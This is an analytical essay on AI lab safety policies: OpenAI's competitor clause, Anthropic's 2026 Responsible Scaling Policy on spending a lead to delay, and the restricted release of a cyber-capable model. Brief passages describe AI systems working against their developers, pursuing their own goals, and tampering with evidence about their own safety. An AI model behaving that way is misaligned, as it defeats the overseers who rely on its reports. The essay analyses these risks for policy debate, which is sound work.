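On 15 April 2025, the day before it released o3, OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its Preparedness Framework. The framework covers three abilities that could cause severe harm: helping to make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches "Critical" if it creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model and while it develops a Critical one.

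Under the new clause, OpenAI may lower its required safeguards in one of these areas if another leading developer has built or released a High or Critical system without comparable protection. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and then meet three conditions:

- it judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- it publicly acknowledges the change, and
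- it keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to back this up.

The reasoning behind the clause is that safeguards do less good when attackers can get the same help elsewhere. If people can get instructions for making a pathogen from a rival's unprotected model, OpenAI's refusal to provide them prevents little harm. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause, and named Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on extreme risks from AI. One problem is that the least careful developer could end up setting the standard. If several companies adopted the same clause and one competitor released a dangerous model with no safeguards, the others would have to stay more careful than that competitor, but could reduce their safeguards to slightly more than none.

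The condition about overall risk should rule out the worst cases, because a second unprotected model can still increase risk by adding users, reliability or convenience. But OpenAI makes that judgement itself. Under the framework, the Safety Advisory Group should also consider the "baseline risk from other deployments" whenever it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. A rival's release can therefore influence an ordinary decision without OpenAI lowering its formal requirements, in which case OpenAI does not have to make the public acknowledgement that the clause requires.

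The clause concerns safeguards and sets no minimum time for tests, but it could still shorten a delay because weaker safeguards can take less time to finish. While OpenAI is the only developer with a High model, it must meet its full requirements, however long that takes. After a less careful rival catches up, OpenAI may be able to release its model with part of that work undone.

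## A lead as the stated condition for delay, from early proposals to Anthropic's 2026 policy

On 24 February 2026, ten months after OpenAI added its clause on less careful rivals, Anthropic issued version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The new version dropped a commitment to hold back any model whose risks Anthropic could not keep acceptably low. An appendix requires Anthropic to delay a very powerful model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that it has contained the danger, or until it no longer believes that it is well ahead. None of the companies in the earlier episodes had promised in advance to use a lead to wait, though some had done so.

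### The case for spending a lead

The idea that a leader should use its head start for safety is older than GPT-2. In a 2017 paper on openness in AI development, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a developer with a comfortable lead can slow down near the end of a project to work on safety, while one in a close race can hardly do so without losing its lead. He saw this as a drawback of openness, since published research and code help followers catch up.

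The full argument for spending a lead needs four premises.

1. The leader has some months before anyone else can build a comparable model.
2. Safety work done in those months reduces the danger by a worthwhile amount.
3. The leader will actually do that work, and will not use the time to get further ahead.
4. The leader can afford to end the delay with a smaller lead.

Later authors have given very different estimates of the time available. In *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, an American company called OpenBrain is about two months ahead of a Chinese competitor when it finds evidence that its best model is working against it. In one ending, OpenBrain carries on and humanity dies out. In the other, it slows down and retrains its models so that people can follow their reasoning, but it stays ahead only because the American government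 gives it much of its domestic competitors' computing power.

In October 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control untrustworthy AI, published "Plans A, B, C, and D", which describes plans for different levels of political support for reducing the risk that AI systems pursue goals of their own. In Plan C, a company uses its own lead over competitors to reduce that risk. In Plan D, the leading company is unwilling to do so, and at most a few dozen employees do what they can with a small share of its computing power.

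| Scenario | Who makes the time available | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | One company, later with government help | About 2 months at the start |
| Greenblatt's Plan C | The leading company alone | 2 to 9 months |
| Greenblatt's Plan B | The US government, by protecting its companies' lead | 1 to 3 years |
| Greenblatt's Plan A | Several countries, by agreement | About 10 years |

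GPT-4's lead of about eleven months would have been more than enough for Plan C, but the typical lead since early 2024, about seven weeks, is just below the range Plan C assumes. However, Greenblatt measures the lead against companies that are less willing to spend time on these risks, so two equally careful companies could be a week apart and both still be months ahead of the less careful ones.

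The main dispute is over how much a few months can achieve. Some dangers may appear only in very capable models, so researchers cannot study them much in advance, and the same models could speed up the research. Both points favour saving the time until models are very capable. But Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, adds that America's lead over China is nowhere near that long. Lifland thinks the best use of a lead is to stop AI research as soon as possible, show China that the danger is serious, and negotiate a slowdown. Lifland would resume research only if the talks failed, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

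Holden Karnofsky expects more from small improvements. In 2022, while helping to run the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, he wrote a series of essays about an imaginary company, Magma, that expects to build transformative AI before less cautious developers do. Magma can use its lead to test and correct its model, share safety methods with competitors, and collect evidence of danger for governments. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 and led the rewriting of its policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) rejects the view that the world will either adopt far better safety measures than anyone now plans or face near-certain disaster. Even two months are useful if risk falls gradually as precautions improve, but if safety requires a decade, two months by themselves achieve almost nothing, although they could still be enough time to start a negotiation.

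The premise that the leader can spare some of its lead is also in doubt, because a leader may have uses for its position other than delay. Amodei describes one way Anthropic influences its rivals. When people accept a job because of one of the company's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He reports that after a few such messages, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He notes that a company that is behind can do this too, but with less effect. Giving up some of its lead would therefore reduce Anthropic's influence, though that influence also depends on having practices that candidates admire, and they might admire a delay that sets the company back.

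### Objections to delay

Developers learn about a model by releasing it. OpenAI improved DALL-E 2's filters by watching real users, and it trained GPT-4 partly on false answers that ChatGPT's users had reported. Society learns too, since few regulators paid attention to chatbots before the public could use one. A company that delays a release may miss faults that customers would have found quickly.

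This argument is good when the harm comes in small amounts that people can notice and correct, such as false answers, but poor when a single failure could kill thousands of people. A company can also get some of the experience without a general release, as OpenAI did when it gave universities the larger versions of GPT-2 under contract. The argument therefore better supports letting some outsiders use a model during a delay than skipping the delay.

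Another difficulty is that the company can keep using the model it is holding back. Suppose a rival is six months behind, and the leader delays its release by six months but uses the model to double the speed of its own research. After six months, the rival has reached the point where the leader started, but the leader has made as much progress as it would have made in a year at its old speed, so its lead has doubled. People outside the company may not know this, because they still see only the older product. Such a delay protects people from misuse of the model, but it makes one company more powerful and may increase the dangers of rapid AI research.

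The obvious remedy is to restrict internal use and further development as well as release. This reduces a company's lead much more than postponing a product does, because the company can't work on its next product in the meantime and loses a month of its lead for every month it waits.

Rivals may also make the delay pointless by catching up. If the leader waits six months and a less careful company then releases an equally dangerous model, the world has the same problem six months later. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that the world could even end up less safe if only careful developers paused, because those with the weakest protections would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research.

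The reply is that the leader can publish what it learns during the delay, which gives rivals better safeguards at little cost, and that a pause might persuade governments to act. Karnofsky doubts that it would persuade them. In the political climate of early 2026, he expects that a company that paused to sound the alarm would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit. He also thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, so the situation is not a prisoner's dilemma in which everyone would prefer mutual restraint.

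He suggests instead that a leader propose a slowdown while it is still winning, when it is "the most credible party to offer or advocate a draw". This is a reason not to use up a lead too early. But saving the lead does not help if the leader never makes the offer, and a leader that expects to do better later can always find a reason to put it off.

The last difficulty is that a developer seldom knows how large its lead is. Even METR, after seeing the best internal models of four companies in early 2026, published no ranking. A company that overestimates its lead may wait until a less careful rival has overtaken it, and one that underestimates its lead may rush unnecessarily. Outside evaluators with access to several companies could in principle tell the leading company that it has time to wait, without revealing anyone's methods. Amodei writes that Anthropic has begun to work with evaluators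 who have much the same access as employees, but comparing companies would require rivals to accept such evaluators too.

### The commitment that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, tied safeguards to a model's capabilities. For each level of danger, it specified protections against misuse and against theft of the model's weights. It required Anthropic to pause if it was about to reach a level without those protections. The last version before the rewrite, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks acceptable.

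The commitment always allowed exceptions. Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund trace its history in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment written in their own names for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research institute. They report that the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was likely to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, was much more permissive. It let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of the danger thresholds without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have to make a serious effort to persuade the US government to regulate the risk.

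Many people nevertheless understood the promise to pause as binding. One critic recalled that Anthropic employees had said more than a dozen times that the policy tied the company to the mast, like Odysseus passing the Sirens. Karnofsky answered that he had seen few specific accounts of who had promised what, though he accepted in his post that Anthropic was responsible for the impression.

Williams and Freund describe the change as a reversal. Anthropic used to start with strong requirements for future models and could relax them if competitors did less. It now starts with weaker requirements and will strengthen them if competitors do more or if it has a clear lead. The existing protections did not change. They include filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and Anthropic still promises to maintain these filters whatever its competitors do.

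### Appendix A

Anthropic put its promises about competitors in Appendix A, which covers three situations.

| Situation | What Anthropic must do | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | Make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | As needed, until it can make the argument or no longer believes that it has a significant lead |
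| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Reduce risk overall at least as well as those competitors | As needed, until it has done so |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor has a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt for similar or less effort or cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

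In both situations that call for a delay, Anthropic must delay development as well as deployment. The policy's section on risk reports refers to models that Anthropic has "internally deployed", so deployment can include use by its own staff. This partly answers the objection about hidden internal use. But the delay applies only "as needed", and Anthropic decides what is needed.

Version 3.0 defines "highly capable" narrowly, as describing a model that could fully automate, or dramatically accelerate, the work of large, first-rate research teams in fields where fast progress could threaten international security or upset the balance of power. Its examples of such fields are weapons development, energy, robotics and AI itself. For now, Anthropic tests only for AI research. A model meets the definition if it could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year.

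Readers complained that this was ambiguous, because it could mean doubling researchers' productivity or doubling the progress they make. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026), in force from 2 April, specified progress. The threshold would be met if Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It would also be met if Anthropic observed or expected twice the rate of progress that it would see without significant help from AI, provided that automated research was plausibly a substantial cause and that the trend could lead to still faster progress.

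A model can therefore be very dangerous without being "highly capable". A model that could break into most of the world's computers, or help a novice make a biological weapon, would not meet the definition on that basis alone. If Anthropic were a year ahead with such a model, Appendix A would not require it to wait, although the company's other safeguards would still apply.

The strong argument that ends a delay is also demanding. For a model above the threshold, the policy's recommendations to the whole industry call for a case in three parts:

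- Nobody, including a team backed by a powerful state, becomes significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing its weights.
- Malicious insiders gain no significant help either, and the company's controls apply even to its chief executive.
- The model has no dangerous goals, or is for some other reason unlikely to cause a catastrophe by itself.

The policy also recommends assuming that a highly capable model may have tampered with the evidence about its own safety. By the time models are that capable, AI systems might be doing much of the research that the safety case relies on.

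The part about theft would probably take longest. It would likely require protection against hacking by well-resourced states. Explaining why he wanted to drop the old promise, Karnofsky wrote that he saw no plausible way to reach such security within about two years without pausing development, possibly for years, or slowing it just as much. If he is right, Anthropic could not complete the argument within any lead an AI company has had so far. The delay would then normally end when the lead did, before the safety work was complete.

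### Why Anthropic changed its policy

Anthropic's official reason is that the danger depends on what all developers do. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and its chief science officer, told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training models while competitors pressed ahead.

Karnofsky's account is more detailed and more critical of the old policy. He had argued for the change since February 2025 and gives three main reasons for it besides competition.

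One argument against the old commitment is that it distorted Anthropic's judgement of its own models. Declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have forced the company to pause, which would have been extremely damaging. Karnofsky writes that he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models were below the thresholds or that safeguards were on track, although he does not think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions.

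Another is what he calls the "grey zone". In May 2025 Anthropic switched on stronger protections against weapons misuse because it could no longer show that the risk was low. More than nine months later, after a large controlled trial and other work, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. A policy that requires a pause as soon as safety becomes uncertain would take effect long before anyone could convince a government of the danger.

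He also found that unreachable goals motivated people less than ambitious ones they could meet. Many departments had worked together to meet the demand for filters that resist jailbreaks. Under the much harder demand for security against states, staff mostly had to choose between projects unlikely to succeed and gradual improvements.

Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, so he is not a neutral judge of whether it should have to stop. But he concedes that companies cannot be left to manage these risks by themselves, and that he does not expect any leading developer to slow down much because of a policy like this one. He describes Appendix A as mainly a signal of Anthropic's intentions, with small benefits and small drawbacks.

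Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but came to support most of it. They argue that Anthropic could keep its promise and fall behind, keep it and later use the way out, or drop it openly. The second option would have tempted the company to argue that its contribution to the danger was small even when it was not. They prefer the third. They also value two documents that the new policy requires, a public list of safety goals and a report every three to six months on the risks of Anthropic's models, including some that only its staff can use.

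They still think the change makes Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, because a risk report that admits to high risk while justifying deployment will not cause the scandal that breaking a promise to pause would have. They worry that other companies will weaken their policies without adding any transparency. They also ask why Anthropic does not campaign harder for regulation if it sees the problem as one of collective action. A commenter under Karnofsky's post similarly wrote that the weaker commitments were predictable but that Karnofsky seemed to treat regulation as somebody else's responsibility.

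The critics have the stronger argument about trust, since Anthropic let people rely on the promise for more than two years. The argument over the promise's merits is closer. The old promise had an exception that any careless competitor could have triggered, so it would probably have failed in the situation its supporters feared. But a pause could have mattered during a period with no such competitor. Appendix A is meant to still cover that case, so its wording matters.

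### Who has to prove what

The duty begins only if Anthropic has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". This is hard to get because it depends on what every rival is doing in private. Suppose Anthropic has four serious rivals and is 90% confident, for each one, that it will not develop such a model soon. If the four are independent, the chance that none of them will is 0.9⁴, or about 66%. Anthropic would then probably have no competitor close behind, but few people would call a 66% chance clear evidence.

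Anthropic needs much less to end the delay. The duty lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead", so a change of belief is enough. The policy does not define "significant" or "soon". Uncertainty can therefore stop a delay from starting or cut short one that has begun.

If the same wording had bound OpenAI in the winter of 2022, and GPT-4 had met the definition, the company would hardly have had to delay the release, because it could not rule out that Google had a comparable model. OpenAI's lead was the largest since 2023, but the evidence for it would not have been clear in time to require a delay.

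Karnofsky defends this allocation of the burden of proof. Outsiders find it very hard to learn a competitor's safeguards or the abilities of a model still in training. He argues that if Anthropic had to pause whenever it lacked evidence about its rivals, it could be forced to make a large sacrifice that nobody thought was good for the company or the world. That is a fair objection to requiring a pause whenever evidence is lacking, but the policy doesn't use any of the standards in between either, such as delaying whenever Anthropic thinks it more likely than not that it is alone.

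### Whether the clause rewards doubt

Under this wording, Anthropic has more freedom if it knows less about its rivals. It does not have to find out how far ahead it is, and Appendix A does not require it to announce which situation it believes it is in. OpenAI, by contrast, must publicly acknowledge when it uses its clause on less careful rivals.

Karnofsky described how the old policy put pressure on Anthropic's staff to conclude that a model was below a threshold. The new policy can similarly put pressure on them to conclude either that a model is not highly capable or that some competitor may be close. This pressure is probably weaker, because the delay would be easier to end, but it affects a judgement that outsiders find even harder to check.

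Competitors could also exploit the clause. A rival that hints at a powerful internal model, truthfully or not, gives Anthropic grounds to stop waiting, and companies have many commercial reasons to drop such hints. A rival that wanted Anthropic to delay would have to prove that it was behind, and few companies would want their investors to see that.

The rest of the policy provides some protection. If Anthropic thinks the industry as a whole poses a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly because others are doing so, its risk report must set out what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards. If the comparison plays a major role in the decision, the report needs approval from both the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to keep the company to its mission. Since version 3.2, in force from 29 April, the trust can also request an outside review and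 must approve the reviewers. A conclusion that Anthropic has no clear lead does not by itself trigger any of these measures, and no outside reviewer can stop a release. Williams and Freund remark that the company still largely assesses itself.

### What a delay under the clause would cost

In the opening illustration, the leader could wait eight months without losing any of its time alone on the market. Anthropic would wait that long if it regarded a lead of less than four months as insignificant. If it waited until only two months of its lead remained, it would lose half of its time alone on the market.

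How much Anthropic gives up by keeping the promise therefore depends on the undefined word "significant". On a generous reading, the company only postpones income, while on a strict one it gives up nearly all the advantage of being first. Even on the generous reading, it would give up more than the illustration suggests, because the clause also covers development and would therefore delay its next model.

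In the terms of the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the clause makes Anthropic's lead the margin it can use for safety. Anthropic may wait for a repair, but the lead may end before the repair is finished. If all the competitors who have caught up can make strong safety arguments, the second situation in Appendix A applies and Anthropic must match them before going ahead. If even one cannot, or Anthropic lacks strong evidence that all of them can, neither duty to delay applies.

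The delay clause in Anthropic's 2026 policy leaves out the most common situation of recent years, a close race between companies whose precautions differ and are partly secret. The clause requires the most caution from Anthropic when it is far ahead and may require none when competition is tight, even though developers are most likely to skip precautions then.

### The freedom to pause in other cases

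Version 3.1 added that Appendix A does not prevent Anthropic from holding back a model in other circumstances, and that the company would "strongly consider" pausing development or deployment to make its models safer even in those circumstances. Anthropic (2026) explained on the policy's web page that this was also true under version 3.0 and that it was only stating the point more clearly.

This sentence adds little in law or in practice, since a company can always decide not to release its own product. It does rule out reading the three situations as the only ones in which Anthropic would consider a delay. It also gives employees something to cite if managers claim that the policy leaves no room for a pause with rivals close behind. Any such pause has to be based on this sentence and on the judgement of Anthropic's leaders.

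The policy gives no criteria for that judgement. Karnofsky writes that a pause by one company could be right in various future circumstances, some of which he has described in a private document. He does not think anyone can yet define these circumstances well enough to base a commitment on them, because they depend on the political climate and on which evidence people would find convincing. Publishing the document without a commitment would at least let outsiders compare a later decision by the company with its earlier thinking.

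### The July revision

Anthropic kept the wording of the three situations in version 3.3, of 26 May 2026, and in version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. But in version 3.4 it raised the threshold for a "highly capable" model, which reduced the number of cases in which it would have to delay.

The policy gives an example of doubling the rate of progress. If the amount of computing and the efficiency of algorithms each normally triple in a year, the combined improvement is ninefold. At twice that rate, two years of progress happen in one, for an improvement of 9 × 9 = 81-fold.

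Suppose that chips become scarcer, progress without AI's help would fall to threefold a year, and AI researchers bring it back up to ninefold. Since 3 × 3 = 9, this is twice the rate the company would expect without them. That was fast enough under the April wording, but the July wording also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate that Anthropic has observed over at least three generations of models without significant help from AI. If that rate was ninefold a year, the threshold is now 81-fold.

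Anthropic explained that it wanted to identify the beginning of dramatic self-improvement. It argued that if AI's contribution only offsets a slowdown elsewhere, progress may well continue at the same pace. That is a reasonable way to define an intelligence explosion but less suitable as a condition for caution, since a company whose models do half of its research may already depend on them in ways it cannot check. The trend must also now seem "likely" to lead to even greater acceleration, whereas the April version required only that it could.

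In the same changelog, Anthropic admitted that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic nevertheless determined in November 2026, based on what it expected from future models, that it had met the threshold. Whether Appendix A requires Anthropic to delay therefore depends mainly on what the company knows about its competitors.

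## Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview, April to June 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic issued the policy with the clause on leads and gave its staff an early version of a new model, Claude Mythos Preview. Six weeks later it announced that it would not release the model to the public, because the model was too good at finding and exploiting security flaws in software. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could repair important software before other developers had a similar model. On 9 June it released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, with filters against the most dangerous uses.

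### The leak and the announcement

Anthropic expected Mythos Preview to be unusually strong before training finished. According to the model's system card, Anthropic held a 24-hour review before letting staff use the model widely, to check that the model would not damage the company's own systems. This was its first such review.

The public learned about the model because Anthropic had mistakenly left nearly 3,000 unpublished files, including a draft announcement, in a publicly searchable data store. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) described the draft on 26 March. Anthropic had written that training was complete and that the model was "currently far ahead of any other AI model in cyber capabilities", but also that it was expensive to run and not ready for general release. The company planned to give access first to organisations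 that defend software, so that they would have a head start.

The draft is useful evidence because Anthropic wrote it before anyone outside the company had questioned its motives, and it already contained both a safety reason and a practical one.

The formal announcement followed on 7 April. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) named eleven partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that maintain important software also got access. Anthropic said Mythos Preview had already found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One flaw had gone undetected for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

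| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 February | Anthropic's staff begin to use an early version |
| 26 March | Fortune reports the leak |
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing, with about 50 organisations |
| 14 April | OpenAI announces GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted users |
| 30 April | The UK's AI Security Institute reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comes close to Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations |
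| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5 to the public |

The organisations added in June came from more than 15 countries and included suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) put the new total at about 200 organisations.

### What Anthropic held back

The organisations included in the restricted release faced hardly any delay. Many partners had been using the model for several weeks before the announcement. Anthropic promised the partners up to $100 million of free usage. After that they would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) the model read and $125 per million it wrote, either directly or through the cloud services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. With a working product, a price and three large distributors, Anthropic could probably have sold the model to everyone in April if it had been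 willing to do so without new safeguards.

Nine weeks after announcing Mythos Preview, Anthropic released a later model of the same class, Fable 5, to the public. It never released Mythos Preview itself to the public. Anthropic also supplies Fable 5 to vetted organisations under the name Claude Mythos 5, with some of the filters removed. It describes Mythos 5 as comparable to Mythos Preview or somewhat stronger in most cases.

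The public release also left out the ability that had caused the concern. When Fable 5's filters detect a request about cybersecurity, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported this restriction in its headline. Nine weeks was therefore the delay for the model's other abilities, such as ordinary programming, office work and most scientific questions outside biology and chemistry. The restriction on hacking was still in place in November, when only vetted organisations could use the latest Mythos model, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

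### How Epoch AI measured the model

Claims about the size of Anthropic's lead depend on which ability is measured. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes two abilities an attacker needs: finding a software flaw and exploiting it, i.e. making the software do something its owner has forbidden.

To measure exploitation, Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index. Few models have scores on every benchmark, so an index of this kind estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. A good score on a hard benchmark therefore counts for more than the same score on an easy one. Epoch AI also corrected for tasks that nobody could solve. For example, the designers of a benchmark of 898 real flaws thought that only 60–70% could be exploited in the way the test required, so Epoch AI treated 65% as a full score.

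It then compared each model with a straight line fitted to progress since early 2025. Mythos Preview reached the score the line predicts for about 7 months later, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best public model that spring, was about 3 months ahead of the line, with an interval of 1 to 5 months.

Much of the evidence for Mythos Preview's jump comes from four sets of tests. Anthropic created one and supported academics in building two others. There is no sign that Anthropic's involvement distorted the scores, but it makes the fourth set, from the UK's AI Security Institute, more valuable as a check.

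Anthropic's own tests also show that Mythos Preview is much better at exploiting software flaws than the company's previous best model, Opus 4.6. *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (Willison, 2026) quotes Anthropic's description of a test in which it gave both models flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla, the browser's developer, had already fixed. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced working exploits 181 times.

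### Two versions and a close rival

Many people nevertheless believed, with some reason, that GPT-5.5 had caught up within weeks. Anthropic had let outsiders test a version of Mythos Preview saved partway through development, but gave Glasswing's members a stronger one in April. Epoch AI finds that the earlier version was very close to GPT-5.5. Several of the first comparisons also used tests on which both models scored near the maximum, so they could hardly show a difference.

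The AI Security Institute's results changed in the same way. The institute runs two simulated attacks on computer networks. One is a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, and the other targets industrial control systems. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which the institute published in April, reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the corporate attack. The institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer version of Mythos Preview and for GPT-5.5.

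| Simulated attack | Mythos Preview, first version tested | Mythos Preview, newer version | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate network | 3 of 10 attempts | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Industrial systems | None | 3 of 10 | None |

Ten attempts are too few for a firm conclusion. If the newer version of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were equally good at the corporate attack, Mythos Preview would still get six or more of the nine successes by chance about 18% of the time. The industrial result also favors Mythos Preview, which makes a real difference more likely.

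On shorter tasks, the ranking was less clear. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 beat Mythos Preview on a range of them. Both models solved nearly all of the longest tasks in the institute's shorter set, which take an expert up to 12 hours, even with a tight limit on how much text they could process. None of the tests included people defending the network, so the institute could not say whether either model would succeed against a well-protected target.

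### Ahead of the trend, ahead of OpenAI

A model 7 months ahead of the trend does not necessarily have a 7-month capability lead over competitors, because the trend describes the pace of the whole field and doesn't predict when any particular company will reach the same level.

If both models had appeared in mid-April, Mythos Preview would have reached the level that the trend predicts for mid-November, and GPT-5.5 the level for mid-July, a gap of four months of normal progress. The two intervals overlap, so the true gap could be close to zero, but it could also be much more than four months. OpenAI might also move faster than the trend, as it had just done with GPT-5.5, or already have a better model in testing. The index covers public results, so it is weak evidence of Anthropic's lead over rivals' internal models.

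Anthropic's beliefs in April matter more for judging its decision. According to Axios, it expected another company to need 6 to 18 months to release a model with similar cybersecurity abilities. Within a month this looked far too long, because the public comparisons used the early version of Mythos Preview. In Epoch AI's later figures, GPT-5.5 was still clearly behind the April version at exploitation in June. Anthropic may therefore have been right about its model's strongest ability, but it was too confident about the many tasks on which the two models were close.

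### What defenders did with the time

Glasswing was a delay to give outsiders time to prepare, so it should be judged mainly by how many flaws the owners of the affected systems fixed. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (22 May 2026) reports that about 50 partner organisations had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 400 of them in its most important systems.

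Epoch AI looked for an effect in public records of software flaws. At 21 well-known organisations, the number of flaws rated high or critical was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above in May. Epoch AI expected these counts to rise further, since organisations often publish flaws well after finding them.

The increase coincides with Glasswing, but it doesn't show that Mythos Preview was much better than older models at finding flaws. Anthropic was giving away up to $100 million of usage, and OpenAI had a programme of its own. If companies spend far more on searching, they will find more flaws even with last year's tools. Separating the effect of a better model from that of more searching would require giving an old and a new model the same budget and code. Mozilla's results come fairly close to this comparison. It fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos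 Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with Opus 4.6. But Anthropic does not say whether Mozilla put the same effort into both searches.

The best-known disappointing result came from curl, a data transfer program with more than twenty billion installations. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, accepted an offer of access through the Linux Foundation. After weeks in which he got no access, somebody else ran the model and sent a report, which arrived on 6 May. According to Stenberg's *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability* (2026), the report listed five security flaws as confirmed. His team accepted one, of low severity, and judged that three were false alarms and the other was an ordinary bug. There were also about twenty other bugs unrelated to security.

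Earlier AI tools had led to 200 to 300 fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months. Stenberg concluded that the excitement about Mythos was "primarily marketing", though he conceded that the model might do better on other software. The comparison puts Mythos Preview at a disadvantage because the earlier tools had already found the easy bugs and curl is among the most thoroughly checked programs in the world. Still, it supports Epoch AI's view that models were already very good at finding flaws. Epoch AI thinks the newer model's advantage in this work comes more from raising fewer false alarms and better judging which flaws are serious.

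For preparation, it hardly matters which model finds a flaw. Fixing flaws turned out to be slower than finding them. Besides its partners' software, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, where volunteers often do the repairs. Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found there as high or critical. Security firms, and occasionally Anthropic, had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 62% were high or critical. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported about 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them, or 14%. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they could not keep up.

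The figure is low partly because the count came early. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the owner 90 days to repair it before publishing the details. Anthropic released Fable 5 only 63 days after announcing Glasswing. If it had released Mythos Preview on 9 June instead, many owners would still have been within the normal time for repairs. The filters on Fable 5 made the short interval less serious by extending defenders' head start against attackers who relied on Anthropic's models, though not against those who might use other models.

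### OpenAI's response

OpenAI responded within a week. On 14 April it announced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI presenting the model as preparation for "increasingly more capable models from OpenAI over the next few months". OpenAI also extended Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme from February in which users who prove their identity with a government document meet fewer refusals. Like Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4-Cyber went first to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, *OpenAI Counters Anthropic’s Mythos With GPT-5.4-Cyber Launch*).

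OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public with strict safeguards and reserved a more permissive version for vetted defenders. Anthropic adopted much the same arrangement in June with Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The main difference in the spring was that Anthropic wanted stronger safeguards before any public release, while OpenAI thought its safeguards for GPT-5.5 were already adequate. Epoch AI reports that sceptics cited the lack of a cyber catastrophe after GPT-5.5's release as a reason to doubt the warnings about Mythos. The lack of a catastrophe is some evidence that public release with safeguards was tolerable, but GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos at exploitation, and a few weeks is a short period to judge from.

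OpenAI's progress probably did not shorten Anthropic's delay. Fable 5 came out almost six weeks after the AI Security Institute had reported GPT-5.5's results. If GPT-5.5 counts as comparable to Mythos Preview, the delay outlasted Anthropic's lead, as the delay of GPT-2 had outlasted OpenAI's; otherwise, Anthropic was still ahead when the delay ended.

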